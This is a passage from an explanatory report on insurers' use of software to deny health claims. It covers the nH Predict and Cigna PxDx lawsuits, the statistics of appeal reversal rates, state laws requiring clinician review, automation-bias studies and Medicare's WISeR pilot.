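Those dates may move again because the parties disagree over the plaintiffs' claim that members overpaid for their insurance. The plaintiffs say members would have paid less had they known that nH Predict would replace the promised review. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) traces this theory back to their first complaint. UnitedHealth maintains that it learned only in April 2026 that the plaintiffs meant to challenge the bids that Medicare Advantage insurers submit to CMS each year. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) invokes the filed-rate doctrine, which bars lawsuits that challenge a price approved by a regulator. It also points out that many members pay no premium, which would make it harder for them to show that they overpaid.

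On 1 September Elkins allowed the company to add this defence. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), she also gave the plaintiffs' experts until 14 October and told the parties to propose new dates for the remaining steps. She did not decide whether the defence is correct, but if it is, the plaintiffs could prove that UnitedHealth broke its promise and still recover little.

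### What a 90% reversal rate can prove

The most widely repeated allegation against nH Predict is that it has a "90% error rate". Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* quotes this figure from the Lokken complaint, along with a claim that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The Humana complaint more exactly alleges that appeals reverse more than 90% of denials. This is an overturn rate, so it excludes patients who did not appeal.

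The gap can be calculated. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, r the share of those appeals that succeed, and u the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every reversal corrects a mistake and every failed appeal was rightly refused, then:

share of all denials that were wrong = ar + (1 − a)u

The share of denials that were wrong is at least ar, if u is zero, and at most ar + (1 − a), if every unappealed denial was wrong. In the complaint, the appeal rate a is 0.002 and the reversal rate r is 0.9, so the true share lies between 0.18% and 99.98%. These two rates therefore barely narrow down how often the insurer was wrong.

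KFF has better figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2024 insurers denied about 4.1 million of nearly 53 million requests for prior authorization, in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of these denials, and about 80% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. So out of every 1,000 denials, insurers fully or partly reversed about 96 and upheld about 24 on appeal, and about 880 were never appealed.

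| If this share of unappealed denials was wrong | Then this share of all denials was wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 18.4% |
| 40% | 44.8% |
| 80% | 80.0% |
| 100% | 97.6% |

Critics who say that insurers get 80% of denials wrong assume that people who appeal have no better cases than people who don't (the fourth row). Insurers who point out that they reverse fewer than one denial in ten assume that everyone with a good case appealed (the first row). Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right.

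The minimum share of mistakes could be lower than 9.6%, because a doctor who appeals often sends a test result or note that was missing from the first request, and the plan may have been right to refuse on what it had. If half of the successful appeals were of this kind, the minimum would fall to 4.8%. But some of the 24 failed appeals may have deserved to succeed, which would raise the number of mistakes.

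Learning about the 880 requires reviewing them. The inspector general of the US health department did this for a random sample of denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Its reviewers found in 2022 that 13% of the refused prior authorization requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. This is far below 80% and suggests that people with strong cases are much more likely to appeal. Even so, if the same share applied to 2024, insurers would have wrongly refused more than 500,000 requests.

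Michigan's fraud findings, by contrast, failed about as often in the agency's own review as on appeal. An overturn rate may therefore estimate the overall error rate well in one system and very poorly in another, and nobody can tell which without checking a sample of decisions.

None of these figures measures nH Predict. KFF and the inspector general counted prior authorization denials for all kinds of care, whether or not software was involved. Most of the Lokken plaintiffs lost coverage in the middle of a stay, when the review is faster and a different body hears the appeal. A reversal in such a case shows that the patient still needed care on the day in question, but not that the forecast was wrong or that it was the reason for the denial.

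The error rate of a forecast also differs from the error rate of a denial. In the invented example, the forecast of 17 days matched the group's average exactly but was exactly right for only one patient in ten, which could be called a 90% error rate. The forecast would still have harmed nobody if staff had used it only to order a walking frame in time. To judge nH Predict, an expert would need its forecasts and an independent assessment of how long each patient needed care. The March order does not give the plaintiffs the data behind the tool, and their contract claims do not require them to prove that its forecasts were poor.

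### Who appeals, and whether AI will change it

The 0.2% appeal rate in the Lokken complaint is much lower than KFF's 12%, which shows how much the rate depends on the kind of insurance and denial. KFF has found that members of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans appeal fewer than 1% of denied claims. Many of those claims are for treatment the patient has already had. A prior authorization denial can prevent the treatment, so a doctor's office that wants to provide it has a reason to do the appeal paperwork.

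A patient in a nursing facility has a harder time appealing. She may be confused or in pain, she has only a couple of days, and the first notice gives her no medical argument to answer. She risks a bill she cannot pay if she stays during the appeal, and may have little left to appeal for if she goes home. Her chances are much better if she has a daughter who can call the reviewer and a doctor who will write a letter. An insurer that kept sending new notices, as Merkley alleges Humana did, would wear down even a patient who kept winning her appeals.

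These obstacles affect what the overturn rate means. If mainly well-supported patients appeal, those who don't may have equally good cases but lack help, which would put the true error share nearer the top of the range. If doctors choose which denials to fight, they will probably choose the ones they expect to win, which would put the true share nearer the bottom. Both patterns probably occur.

Cheap AI tools could remove part of the burden of appealing. Services such as Counterforce Health and Fight Health Insurance use language models to draft appeal letters from a denial notice and a patient's records. The national appeal rate for Medicare Advantage shows little sign of an effect so far. It was about 12% in both 2023 and 2024, but KFF's data stop there, before many people used these tools. The success rates that such companies publish may overstate the tools' effect, because people who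 seek out an appeal service may have stronger cases than people who do not. Drafting tools also work best when the denial gives a reason that the letter can answer, which a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage does not.

If the tools spread, the overturn rate will become even harder to interpret. Suppose patients start to appeal 40% of denials instead of 12%, and only half of all appeals succeed because the extra cases are weaker. An insurer could present the fall in the overturn rate from 80% to 50% as proof that its decisions had improved, even though reviewers would now be reversing 20% of all denials, up from about 10%. The possible range for the share of denials that were wrong would narrow to between 20% and 80%.

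## Cigna's PxDx and laws that require a clinician to decide

UnitedHealth says that physicians make its denials and that nH Predict only helps staff plan. Cigna gives a similar account of PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", a much simpler program that compares two codes on a medical bill and makes no forecasts. A doctor employed by Cigna signs the resulting denials, but critics say the signature is a formality. This matters because many health plans promise that a doctor will decide what is medically necessary, and several states' laws require it.

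### A list of codes and a batch of signatures

For each test or treatment that PxDx covers, Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify it. When a doctor sends a bill, the software looks for the patient's diagnosis on the list. If A(p) is the set of accepted diagnoses for procedure p, the software approves a claim with diagnosis d when

d ∈ A(p)

and otherwise sends it to a medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims. For a vitamin D test the set contains more than 200 codes, according to Cigna.

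In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Former employees said the directors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took 10 seconds.

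Cigna called the report inaccurate. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company said that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. It also said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost services, checks claims after the patient has had the treatment, and automatically pays 94% of them. Doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a service Cigna refuses to pay for.

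Most of this is compatible with ProPublica's figures. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims checked, PxDx handled about 5 million claims in two months and paid 4.7 million of them at once. A high approval rate helps doctors waiting for payment, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the other 300,000 claims. Cigna does dispute the 1.2-second figure. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides of a lawsuit over PxDx, it promised evidence that the figure was wrong but gave no alternative.

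Cigna (2023) also insisted that PxDx was "software (not artificial intelligence or an algorithm)", and Cigna (2025) denied in court that it was an algorithm. According to every published account, the company is right that PxDx does not learn from data. But an algorithm, in the usual sense, is a fixed series of steps, so looking up a code on a list is an algorithm. In the same court filing, Cigna admitted that it used the PxDx process to determine whether some services were medically necessary. Cigna counts the doctor's sign-off as part of that process, so it did not admit that the software decided alone.

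### Why a quick denial pays

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the team that built PxDx, told ProPublica that small claims had cost more to review than to pay. Former executives said an ordinary denial cost up to a few hundred dollars because a nurse screened the claim before a medical director reviewed it.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list. Until then it had paid for every test of this kind without review. Its staff estimated that PxDx would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. An insurer that spent $200 on a full review would lose $65 by refusing a $135 claim, but it would save nearly all of the $135 if the review cost almost nothing. Cigna added the test, although its staff acknowledged in their presentation that the denials would create "a negative customer experience".

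This does not show that the denials were wrong. Muney said the system let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to refuse, and Cigna says the savings go to its clients, mostly employers, rather than to its own profits. But the arithmetic suggests that Cigna would probably go back to paying for many cheap tests if it had to review each claim properly.

Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. After the report, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to the company about a reversal rate of roughly 80% on some of its prior authorization denials, according to ProPublica. She suggested that PxDx might also be making people pay for care their plans covered. That is possible, but the reversal rate for one kind of denial is poor evidence about another, especially when so few people appeal.

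### What the denial letter has to contain

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and in autumn 2021 a blood test showed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the denial about seven months after the test.

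A better letter for a denial like this could be the single sentence "The diagnosis your doctor gave is not one for which we cover this test." His doctor could then check whether the code was wrong or left something out. Cigna says it does tell doctors in its letters that they can resubmit a claim with an updated code, and that the software then pays it automatically. The list is based on coverage policies that Cigna already publishes, so this explanation would reveal little that is secret, though an insurer might worry that it encourages doctors to choose whichever code gets paid.

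ERISA's claims regulation already entitles members to the specific reasons for a denial and, at least on request, the internal criteria and clinical judgment behind it. The PxDx list of accepted diagnoses is clearly such a criterion. Separate federal rules under the Affordable Care Act require most employer plans to explain any denial code and, on request, to provide the diagnosis and treatment codes on the claim. A member could use those diagnosis and treatment codes and the list to repeat the software's check herself.

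Even if a trained model's score is not a "criterion", members who appeal can ask for every document relevant to their claim. The regulation defines "relevant" broadly to include anything the plan considered or generated while making the decision, even if the plan did not rely on it. A forecast or score in the member's file would seem to qualify. The model's source code and training data probably would not, because they existed before the member made a claim.

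Neither set of rules expressly requires the insurer to disclose in the letter that software flagged the claim or how long the doctor spent on it. An insurer could therefore send a complete and accurate letter about the mismatch between two codes, and the member could still believe that a doctor had studied her case.

### Kisting-Leung, claim by claim

A lawsuit against Cigna over PxDx began in California in July 2023 and had six plaintiffs by June 2024. On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At that stage a judge mostly assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so he did not decide whether Cigna's doctors really spent 1.2 seconds on a claim.

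| Plaintiffs | Unpaid benefits | Breach of fiduciary duty | California unfair competition law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kisting-Leung, Thornhill, Bredlow | Dismissed | Dismissed for lack of standing | Dismissed for lack of standing |
| Rentsch | Dismissed, and also too late | Proceeds | Dismissed as too late |
| Dababneh, Abbas | Dismissed | Proceeds | Proceeds |

**Standing.** To sue in a US federal court, a person must have been injured by the conduct she is suing over. In a sworn statement submitted by Cigna, Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers, said that it had not used PxDx on the claims of the three plaintiffs in the first row. She said that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy, and that Cigna had no such letters for these three. Cigna had recorded other reasons for how it handled their claims. For example,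 Cigna (2024) said that it closed Cristina Thornhill's claim because it never received the medical records it had requested.

The plaintiffs believed that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence to counter Kessel's. They were at a disadvantage because the two sides had not begun to exchange evidence and only Cigna could see which claims had gone through the software. Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is still named, could not pursue the claims about PxDx.

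**Time limits.** Randall Rentsch said he first learned of PxDx from the 2023 article, but his own complaint stated that a 2016 denial letter had mentioned it. Drozd held that his state-law claim was therefore too late. The fiduciary claim survived because its time limit depends on what a person actually knew, not on what he could have worked out from a letter. Cigna has since denied sending Rentsch the letter.

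**Unpaid benefits.** The plaintiffs also asked for the money Cigna had refused to pay. Drozd dismissed this claim for all six because they had not identified any plan term that entitled them to the treatment. Kisting-Leung had quoted Cigna's coverage policy on ultrasounds, but Drozd pointed out that a policy Cigna uses to judge claims is not the plan itself. A patient who receives the insurer's standard and shows that she meets it may therefore still have an inadequate legal claim. Drozd allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, but they chose not to.

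Under ERISA, an administrator that decides claims has a fiduciary duty to follow the plan's terms and act in the members' interest. The plaintiffs alleged that their plans promised decisions on medical necessity "by a Medical Director". Cigna answered that, even by the plaintiffs' account, the people using PxDx to deny claims were doctors.

Courts often defer to an administrator's reading of its own plan. Drozd assumed that he should defer here but still ruled against Cigna. He held that a plan promising a medical director's decision does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Cigna could still win by proving that its directors made real decisions. The company says its directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, and could disagree with the software.

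If the plaintiffs win, the remedy they are most likely to get is an order requiring Cigna to change how it handles claims. They also want Cigna to give up money it gained from the practice, but Drozd did not decide whether they could get it.

**California law.** Section 1367.01(e) of the state's Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed physician or another competent licensed health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The state's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs sue over a business practice that breaks another law, and Drozd held that the alleged 1.2-second reviews would violate section 1367.01(e). The plaintiffs also alleged that Cigna had not given the true reasons for its denials, as another part of section 1367.01 requires. Because one valid theory was enough for the claim to proceed, Drozd did not have to decide whether a denial letter is untrue if it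 does not mention the software.

The case has moved slowly since then but is further along than the one against UnitedHealth. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and the lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The filing names only Samantha Dababneh and Rentsch as plaintiffs. In it, the parties ask the judge to set a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent a class, with the last brief on it due in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. The parties are sharing evidence and witnesses with *Snyder v. Cigna*, a similar case in Connecticut.

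### States that reserve denials for clinicians

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, added rules on software to section 1367.01 and to the state's insurance code. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" used to review medical necessity, so Cigna's objection to the word "algorithm" would not help the company. The tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

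The denials in *Kisting-Leung* predate SB 1120, and Drozd relied on the older subsection, which specifies only who must decide. SB 1120 also specifies what that person must consider, which would make it harder to defend a denial by a doctor who saw two codes and no patient history.

Four other states passed related laws in 2025. Texas's SB 815, Arizona's HB 2175, Maryland's HB 820 and Nebraska's LB 77 differ in ways that would matter to a system like PxDx:

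| State | Limit on denials for medical necessity | Disclosure, individual data and audit |
|---|---|---|
| California | The tool may not deny, delay or modify care | Written policies must describe how the plan uses and oversees the tool; the tool must use the patient's own data and not only a group data set; regulators may inspect it |
| Maryland | The tool may not deny, delay or modify care | Similar to California's rules, with a review of the tool's performance at least every quarter |
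| Texas | An automated system may not make the denial "wholly or partly" | The insurance commissioner may audit the system's use at any time |
| Arizona | A medical director must review each denial individually and use independent judgment | No special rules for software |
| Nebraska | An AI-based algorithm may not be the sole basis for a denial | The reviewing company must disclose its use of AI to the state, doctors and members, and on its website |

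Nebraska's rule is the easiest to satisfy. An insurer could argue that a doctor's signature supplies a second basis for the denial, or that matching codes is not AI. Texas's law is stricter as written, and its definition of an algorithm is broad enough to include code matching. But "partly" is hard to apply when software only selects claims for a doctor to read. If selecting a claim counts as partly making the denial, the law forbids a very common way of sorting work, and if it does not, a doctor who always agrees with the software may comply. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, avoids this difficulty by regulating the doctor's conduct instead of the software. A doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds would almost certainly violate it.

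These laws are weaker on disclosure. Thornhill could not have learned from a website notice about an insurer's use of AI whether PxDx had handled her own claim, which was the fact she needed in court. California's required disclosures appear in the plan's written policies. A denial letter would be far more useful to a patient deciding whether to appeal if it included the clinical reason and the statement "software selected this claim for denial, and Dr Smith reviewed your records."

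State regulators are the main enforcers of these laws and can demand files that a patient cannot, but they may not know where to look without a complaint or a leak. After ProPublica described PxDx to it, the Maryland Insurance Administration said the system raised "some red flags", and a former California insurance commissioner thought the speed of the reviews justified an investigation. Neither state had a law about software at the time, but both already expected a genuine medical review.

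### How far state law can reach

ERISA's preemption of state law has an exception for laws that regulate insurance, and in *Kisting-Leung* Drozd held that section 1367.01(e) falls within it. The law is aimed at insurers, and it changes the bargains they can offer, since a Californian can no longer accept decisions by software in return for a lower premium. He also thought that requiring a clinician to decide would probably lead insurers to pay more claims.

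The exception does not help workers whose employer pays claims from its own funds and hires Cigna only to administer them. Two workers with the same illness and the same Cigna medical director can therefore have different rights depending on how their employers fund their plans, which neither is likely to know. For Medicare Advantage, federal law overrides nearly all such state rules, as the families suing UnitedHealth found.

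An insurer in a later case could raise another defence, even for an insured plan, because federal courts also reject state claims that duplicate or add to ERISA's own remedies. Cigna told the court that it was not raising this defence, so Drozd did not consider it.

Federal politicians have tried to displace state AI laws more broadly. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI or automated decision systems for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also required the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and put some states at risk of losing broadband funding.

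An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the order's force depends on winning lawsuits or persuading Congress to act. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 gives state health insurance laws some extra protection, because under it courts do not read a general federal statute as overriding state insurance regulation unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. Congress could still write one that does. Arizona's approach would probably be the hardest to displace, because a law requiring medical directors to review denials individually is not an AI law.

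### Whether clinicians correct the software

All these laws rely on a human reviewer to catch at least some of the software's mistakes. Researchers have tested whether people catch such mistakes in medicine and public administration, but seldom with the doctors who review insurance claims.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

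Jabbour and colleagues found a similar effect in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. A reasonably good model raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while a model with a built-in bias lowered it by about 11. Some participants also saw images highlighting what the model had relied on. These should have exposed the bias, but they did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

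People don't always defer to algorithms, however. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied real decisions by child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, after a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation. In two Dutch experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert, so some apparent trust in machines may be ordinary trust in advice.

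The Allegheny staff could read the allegations and look up the family's history, so they had information that might contradict the score. According to the former employees, Cigna's medical directors had no such information. A doctor who sees only a procedure code and a diagnosis code has the same facts as PxDx and can do little more than repeat its comparison. The reason to pay van Terheyden's claim was in his medical record, so giving the doctor a full minute instead of 1.2 seconds would not have helped unless the doctor could see that record.

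Incentives probably matter too. ProPublica reported that Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled, though the company says the directors have no incentive to deny claims. None of the experiments put participants under that kind of pressure, so their results may overstate how often a busy reviewer would disagree.

A regulator could measure this directly by having an insurer add claims that the software had wrongly marked for denial to the doctors' queue, then counting how many the doctors approved. If a medical director approved none of them, it would be hard to say that the director was making the decisions.

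## Medicare's AI review pilot and the duty to give a specific reason

In January 2026 Medicare began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in which software may approve a request for treatment but a clinician must review every refusal. Several states had already written similar safeguards into law. The pilot pays technology companies a share of the spending they prevent. In the same month a separate federal rule, CMS-0057-F, began requiring many health insurers to give doctors a specific reason when they refuse prior authorization. Both measures come from CMS, which runs Medicare.

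### Which services WISeR covers

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, had rarely required prior authorization. The WISeR pilot introduces it for selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one company assigned to each state. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) lists the planned services, including implanted nerve stimulators, steroid injections for back pain, neck fusion, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. The list has since changed. Deep brain stimulation was planned but is not among the 12 services listed by Virtix Health, the company that reviews requests in Washington.

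CMS chose services that are rarely urgent, already have published coverage criteria and have a history of overuse or fraud. It cited an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value care in 2022. It also had some evidence that prior authorization reduces spending. After Medicare introduced it for a few outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and vein treatment, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. Prior authorization can also protect patients from being injured by unnecessary operations.

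### From request to refusal

A doctor who wants to implant a stimulator can send the patient's records to the company, either directly or through the contractor that handles Medicare claims in the doctor's state. The company first checks the patient's identity and the billing details, and dismisses the request if they are invalid. CGS Medicare, the claims contractor in Ohio, advises doctors to leave out a patient's middle initial because it can cause problems when the company verifies eligibility.

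The company's software and clinicians then compare the records with Medicare's criteria. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company should normally decide within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. A doctor can also skip the request and treat the patient first. In that case the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, and the doctor has 45 days to supply the records.

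Software may approve a request alone, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Virtix Health promises on its *WISeR Model* page that a licensed, board-certified physician does this, but doctors have little means of checking. In *WISeR in Practice*, the company's published set of webinar questions, someone asked what proof it would give that a suitable physician had taken part in a denial, such as the reviewer's name, specialty and time of review. The company answered that its discussions between doctors are live and that callers may ask about the physician's background. That helps a doctor who requests a discussion, but it does not document who made the original decision.

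### Why critics say the payment rewards denial

For each refusal that stands, CMS pays the company:

payment = B × (1 − d) × 25% × q

B is what Medicare typically spends in that area when it pays for the service. The discount d is the share of such claims that Medicare's ordinary contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, and q is a multiplier for quality. Using invented figures, if B is $8,000 and d is 3%, a company with a full quality score earns $1,940 for a denial and nothing for an approval. Medicare reimburses its ordinary claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office.

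CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* gives several reasons why the companies should not refuse valid requests. A company loses its payment if it approves a resubmitted request or if the claim succeeds on appeal. It must cover the cost of reviewing every resubmission, and it gets only one payment however many times it refuses the same request. CMS also audits decisions and can remove a company that makes too many mistakes.

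These safeguards work best against refusals that doctors fight. If a company wrongly refuses ten of the $8,000 procedures, and doctors get eight of the refusals reversed but give up on the other two, the company earns $3,880 from those two. It profits if its 18 clinician reviews (ten first refusals and eight resubmissions) cost less than about $216 each. With a $300 injection, the company would earn only about $146, or $8 a review, so wrongful refusals would probably lose money. The incentive is therefore a greater concern for expensive implants and operations than for injections.

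The quality multiplier does little to change this. It is 100% for a quality score of 85 or more, 95% for a score from 60 to 84 and 90% for anything lower. Even the worst score costs a company only a tenth of its pay, so the main deterrent against poor quality has to be the threat of removal from the pilot.

### The letter and the missing appeal

A refusal letter goes to the doctor, with a copy to the patient. The guide requires a "detailed explanation for the decision" and instructions for resubmitting the request or asking to discuss it with another clinician. CMS's *WISeR Prior Authorization Reason Codes and Statements* (2026) supplies standard sentences for the explanation, most of which begin by saying that the documentation is insufficient. Some are much easier to answer than others:

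| Treatment | Standard reason, in summary | What the doctor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sacral nerve stimulator for incontinence | No proof that a trial improved symptoms by at least 50%, as measured in the patient's diary | Send the diary |
| Surgery on nerve tracts | No proof that conventional treatments failed or that the patient could not tolerate them | List the treatments tried, without knowing which one the reviewer doubted |
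| Vagus nerve stimulator | The records contain a contraindication, meaning a reason the implant would be unsafe | Ask which contraindication |

These are more useful than the bare phrase "not medically necessary" that Cigna sent Nick van Terheyden. But two of the codes for vagus nerve stimulation have the same wording, and every sentence comes with a string of legal citations. A code identifies the criterion that the request failed but includes nothing from the patient's own file, so a company that sends only the code would hardly be giving a detailed explanation.

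A doctor may resubmit a refused request as often as she likes. She can also ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the condition, who must normally reach a decision within 24 hours of the conversation. Neither she nor the patient can formally appeal the refusal. To get a decision that can be appealed, she has to perform the procedure, bill Medicare and wait for it to deny the claim. Before the procedure, she must warn the patient in writing that Medicare will probably not pay, and this warning can make the patient responsible for the bill. A Medicare Advantage member can appeal a refused request before having the treatment.

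Few patients will risk having to pay for an implant themselves to obtain an appeal. For everyone else, the only reviewer is the company that refused the request, and it keeps its payment only if the refusal stands. This is a serious weakness. It also makes the rule that takes back payments after successful appeals less effective, since most refusals will never be appealed.

### The first year

The companies struggled from the start. Letters that CMS sent four of the six between January and March became public through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes them:

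| Company and state | What CMS wrote |
|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Zyter, Arizona | The company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Doctors complained of blank or incomplete letters, and the pattern of denials raised questions |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | The online portal was not working a month after it was due to open, even with an extension |

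Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said the faults were technical and had not affected clinical review. But a blank letter does not meet the duty to explain, even if the cause is technical, because the doctor cannot tell what to send next.

In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. The hospitals' trade association ran the survey and a Democratic senator published it, and neither was neutral, but the delays are consistent with the backlogs CMS found. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, reports that EFF's first batch of about 1,000 pages also contained reports of harm to patients. The letters Hanson describes do not show that anyone lost necessary care.

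A study by Neprash and Barnett, published in *JAMA* in October, compared the six states with others over WISeR's first six months. Use of steroid injections fell by about 15% and use of the other targeted services by about 20%, while use of untargeted services did not change significantly, according to Levin-Scherz (2026) in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. The data were not limited to Medicare patients, so use may have fallen more among people subject to WISeR.

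CMS can reasonably treat this as evidence that the pilot changes what doctors do, but it does not show that the missing procedures were wasteful. The researchers counted procedures rather than refusals, and the six months they studied included the worst of the backlogs, so some patients may have been waiting for approval and some doctors may have stopped requesting it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need each company's approval rate and data on the later health of the patients it refused. Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data in June (Olsen 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

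Congress has come close to stopping the pilot. In May GAO decided that CMS should have submitted the notice creating WISeR to Congress before it took effect. GAO pointed out that the notice imposed new requirements on doctors and could affect which claims Medicare paid, rejecting the health department's argument that it was only guidance. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have cut off the pilot's funding. The bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 46 to 50 along party lines against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

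### The rule on specific reasons

CMS-0057-F covers far more people than WISeR. The rule applies to Medicare Advantage insurers, state Medicaid and children's health insurance programmes, the private plans they hire, and insurers that sell through the federal marketplace. In its call for applicants, CMS also required the WISeR companies to follow the rule's applicable provisions on notices, deadlines and public reporting.

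| | WISeR | CMS-0057-F |
|---|---|---|
| Reason owed | A detailed explanation | A specific reason |
| Who must receive it | The doctor, with a copy to the patient | The doctor |
| Usual deadline | 3 days, or 2 if urgent | 7 days, or 72 hours if urgent (federal marketplace insurers are exempt from these limits) |
| Main sanction | CMS withholds payment or removes the company | CMS or a state penalises the insurer under its programme rules |

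The rule does not define "specific". CMS gave examples in its commentary, such as citing the coverage criterion, explaining how the documents fell short, or noting that the patient had already received a similar service. An insurer could argue that any one of these is enough, so it might comply by citing a criterion without discussing the patient. The insurer does not have to disclose whether software was used in the decision.

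CMS-0057-F also leaves out prescription drugs, most employer health plans and claims for treatment the patient has already had, so it would not have helped most people whose claims went through Cigna's PxDx. Separate rules govern the letters patients receive. A patient or doctor who gets a vague reason cannot sue under CMS-0057-F and has to complain to the regulator, which may not act on a single letter.

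Insurers had to publish their first figures by 31 March 2026. Those figures cover 2025, before the duty to give a specific reason began, so they are only a baseline. The first figures that could show any effect of the duty are due by the end of March 2027.

Even then they will be hard to interpret, because each insurer reports one approval rate for all services combined. A plan that approves 99% of 9,500 requests for scans and half of 500 requests for nursing care can report an approval rate of 96.6%, and readers couldn't tell from that figure that it refused half the nursing requests. Readers also need to know how a plan calculated the share of requests "approved after appeal", because it could divide its reversals by all appeals, all refusals or all requests.

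### Contesting a criterion that a model applied

A reason such as "the records do not show that conventional treatment failed" gives both the coverage criterion and the finding that the records do not meet it. If the criterion is factual, the doctor can dispute the finding without understanding the model. For example, if the policy requires a 50% improvement and a patient's diary shows 60%, it does not matter to her why the software missed the diary, as long as the next reviewer reads it.

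Criteria that require judgement are harder. If a patient gave up physiotherapy after two painful weeks, it may be unclear whether the treatment "failed". A model trained on past decisions could have learned to expect six weeks even if the policy sets no minimum. The letter would then cite the published criterion while the software in effect applied a stricter one, and the doctor could not tell. Nobody has shown that this happens in WISeR, but a standard sentence about insufficient documentation would not reveal it.

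The same sentence is also of little help when the software has misread a file. If the software skipped a faxed page, a doctor whose records are complete does not know what to add. She may send the same pages again and get the same answer.

A better letter would name the criterion, list the documents the reviewer considered and state what was missing. It might say, "We found physiotherapy notes for 3 to 17 March and no later treatment." The doctor could then see that the April notes had been lost, or that the reviewer wanted a longer course of treatment than the policy requires. To write this letter, the company needs a record of what its clinician checked, which is much easier to produce than an account of the model's internal calculations. The letter would still be unreliable if the clinician had copied the software's summary without opening the file, but the doctor who wrote the notes is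 well placed to notice what the summary left out.

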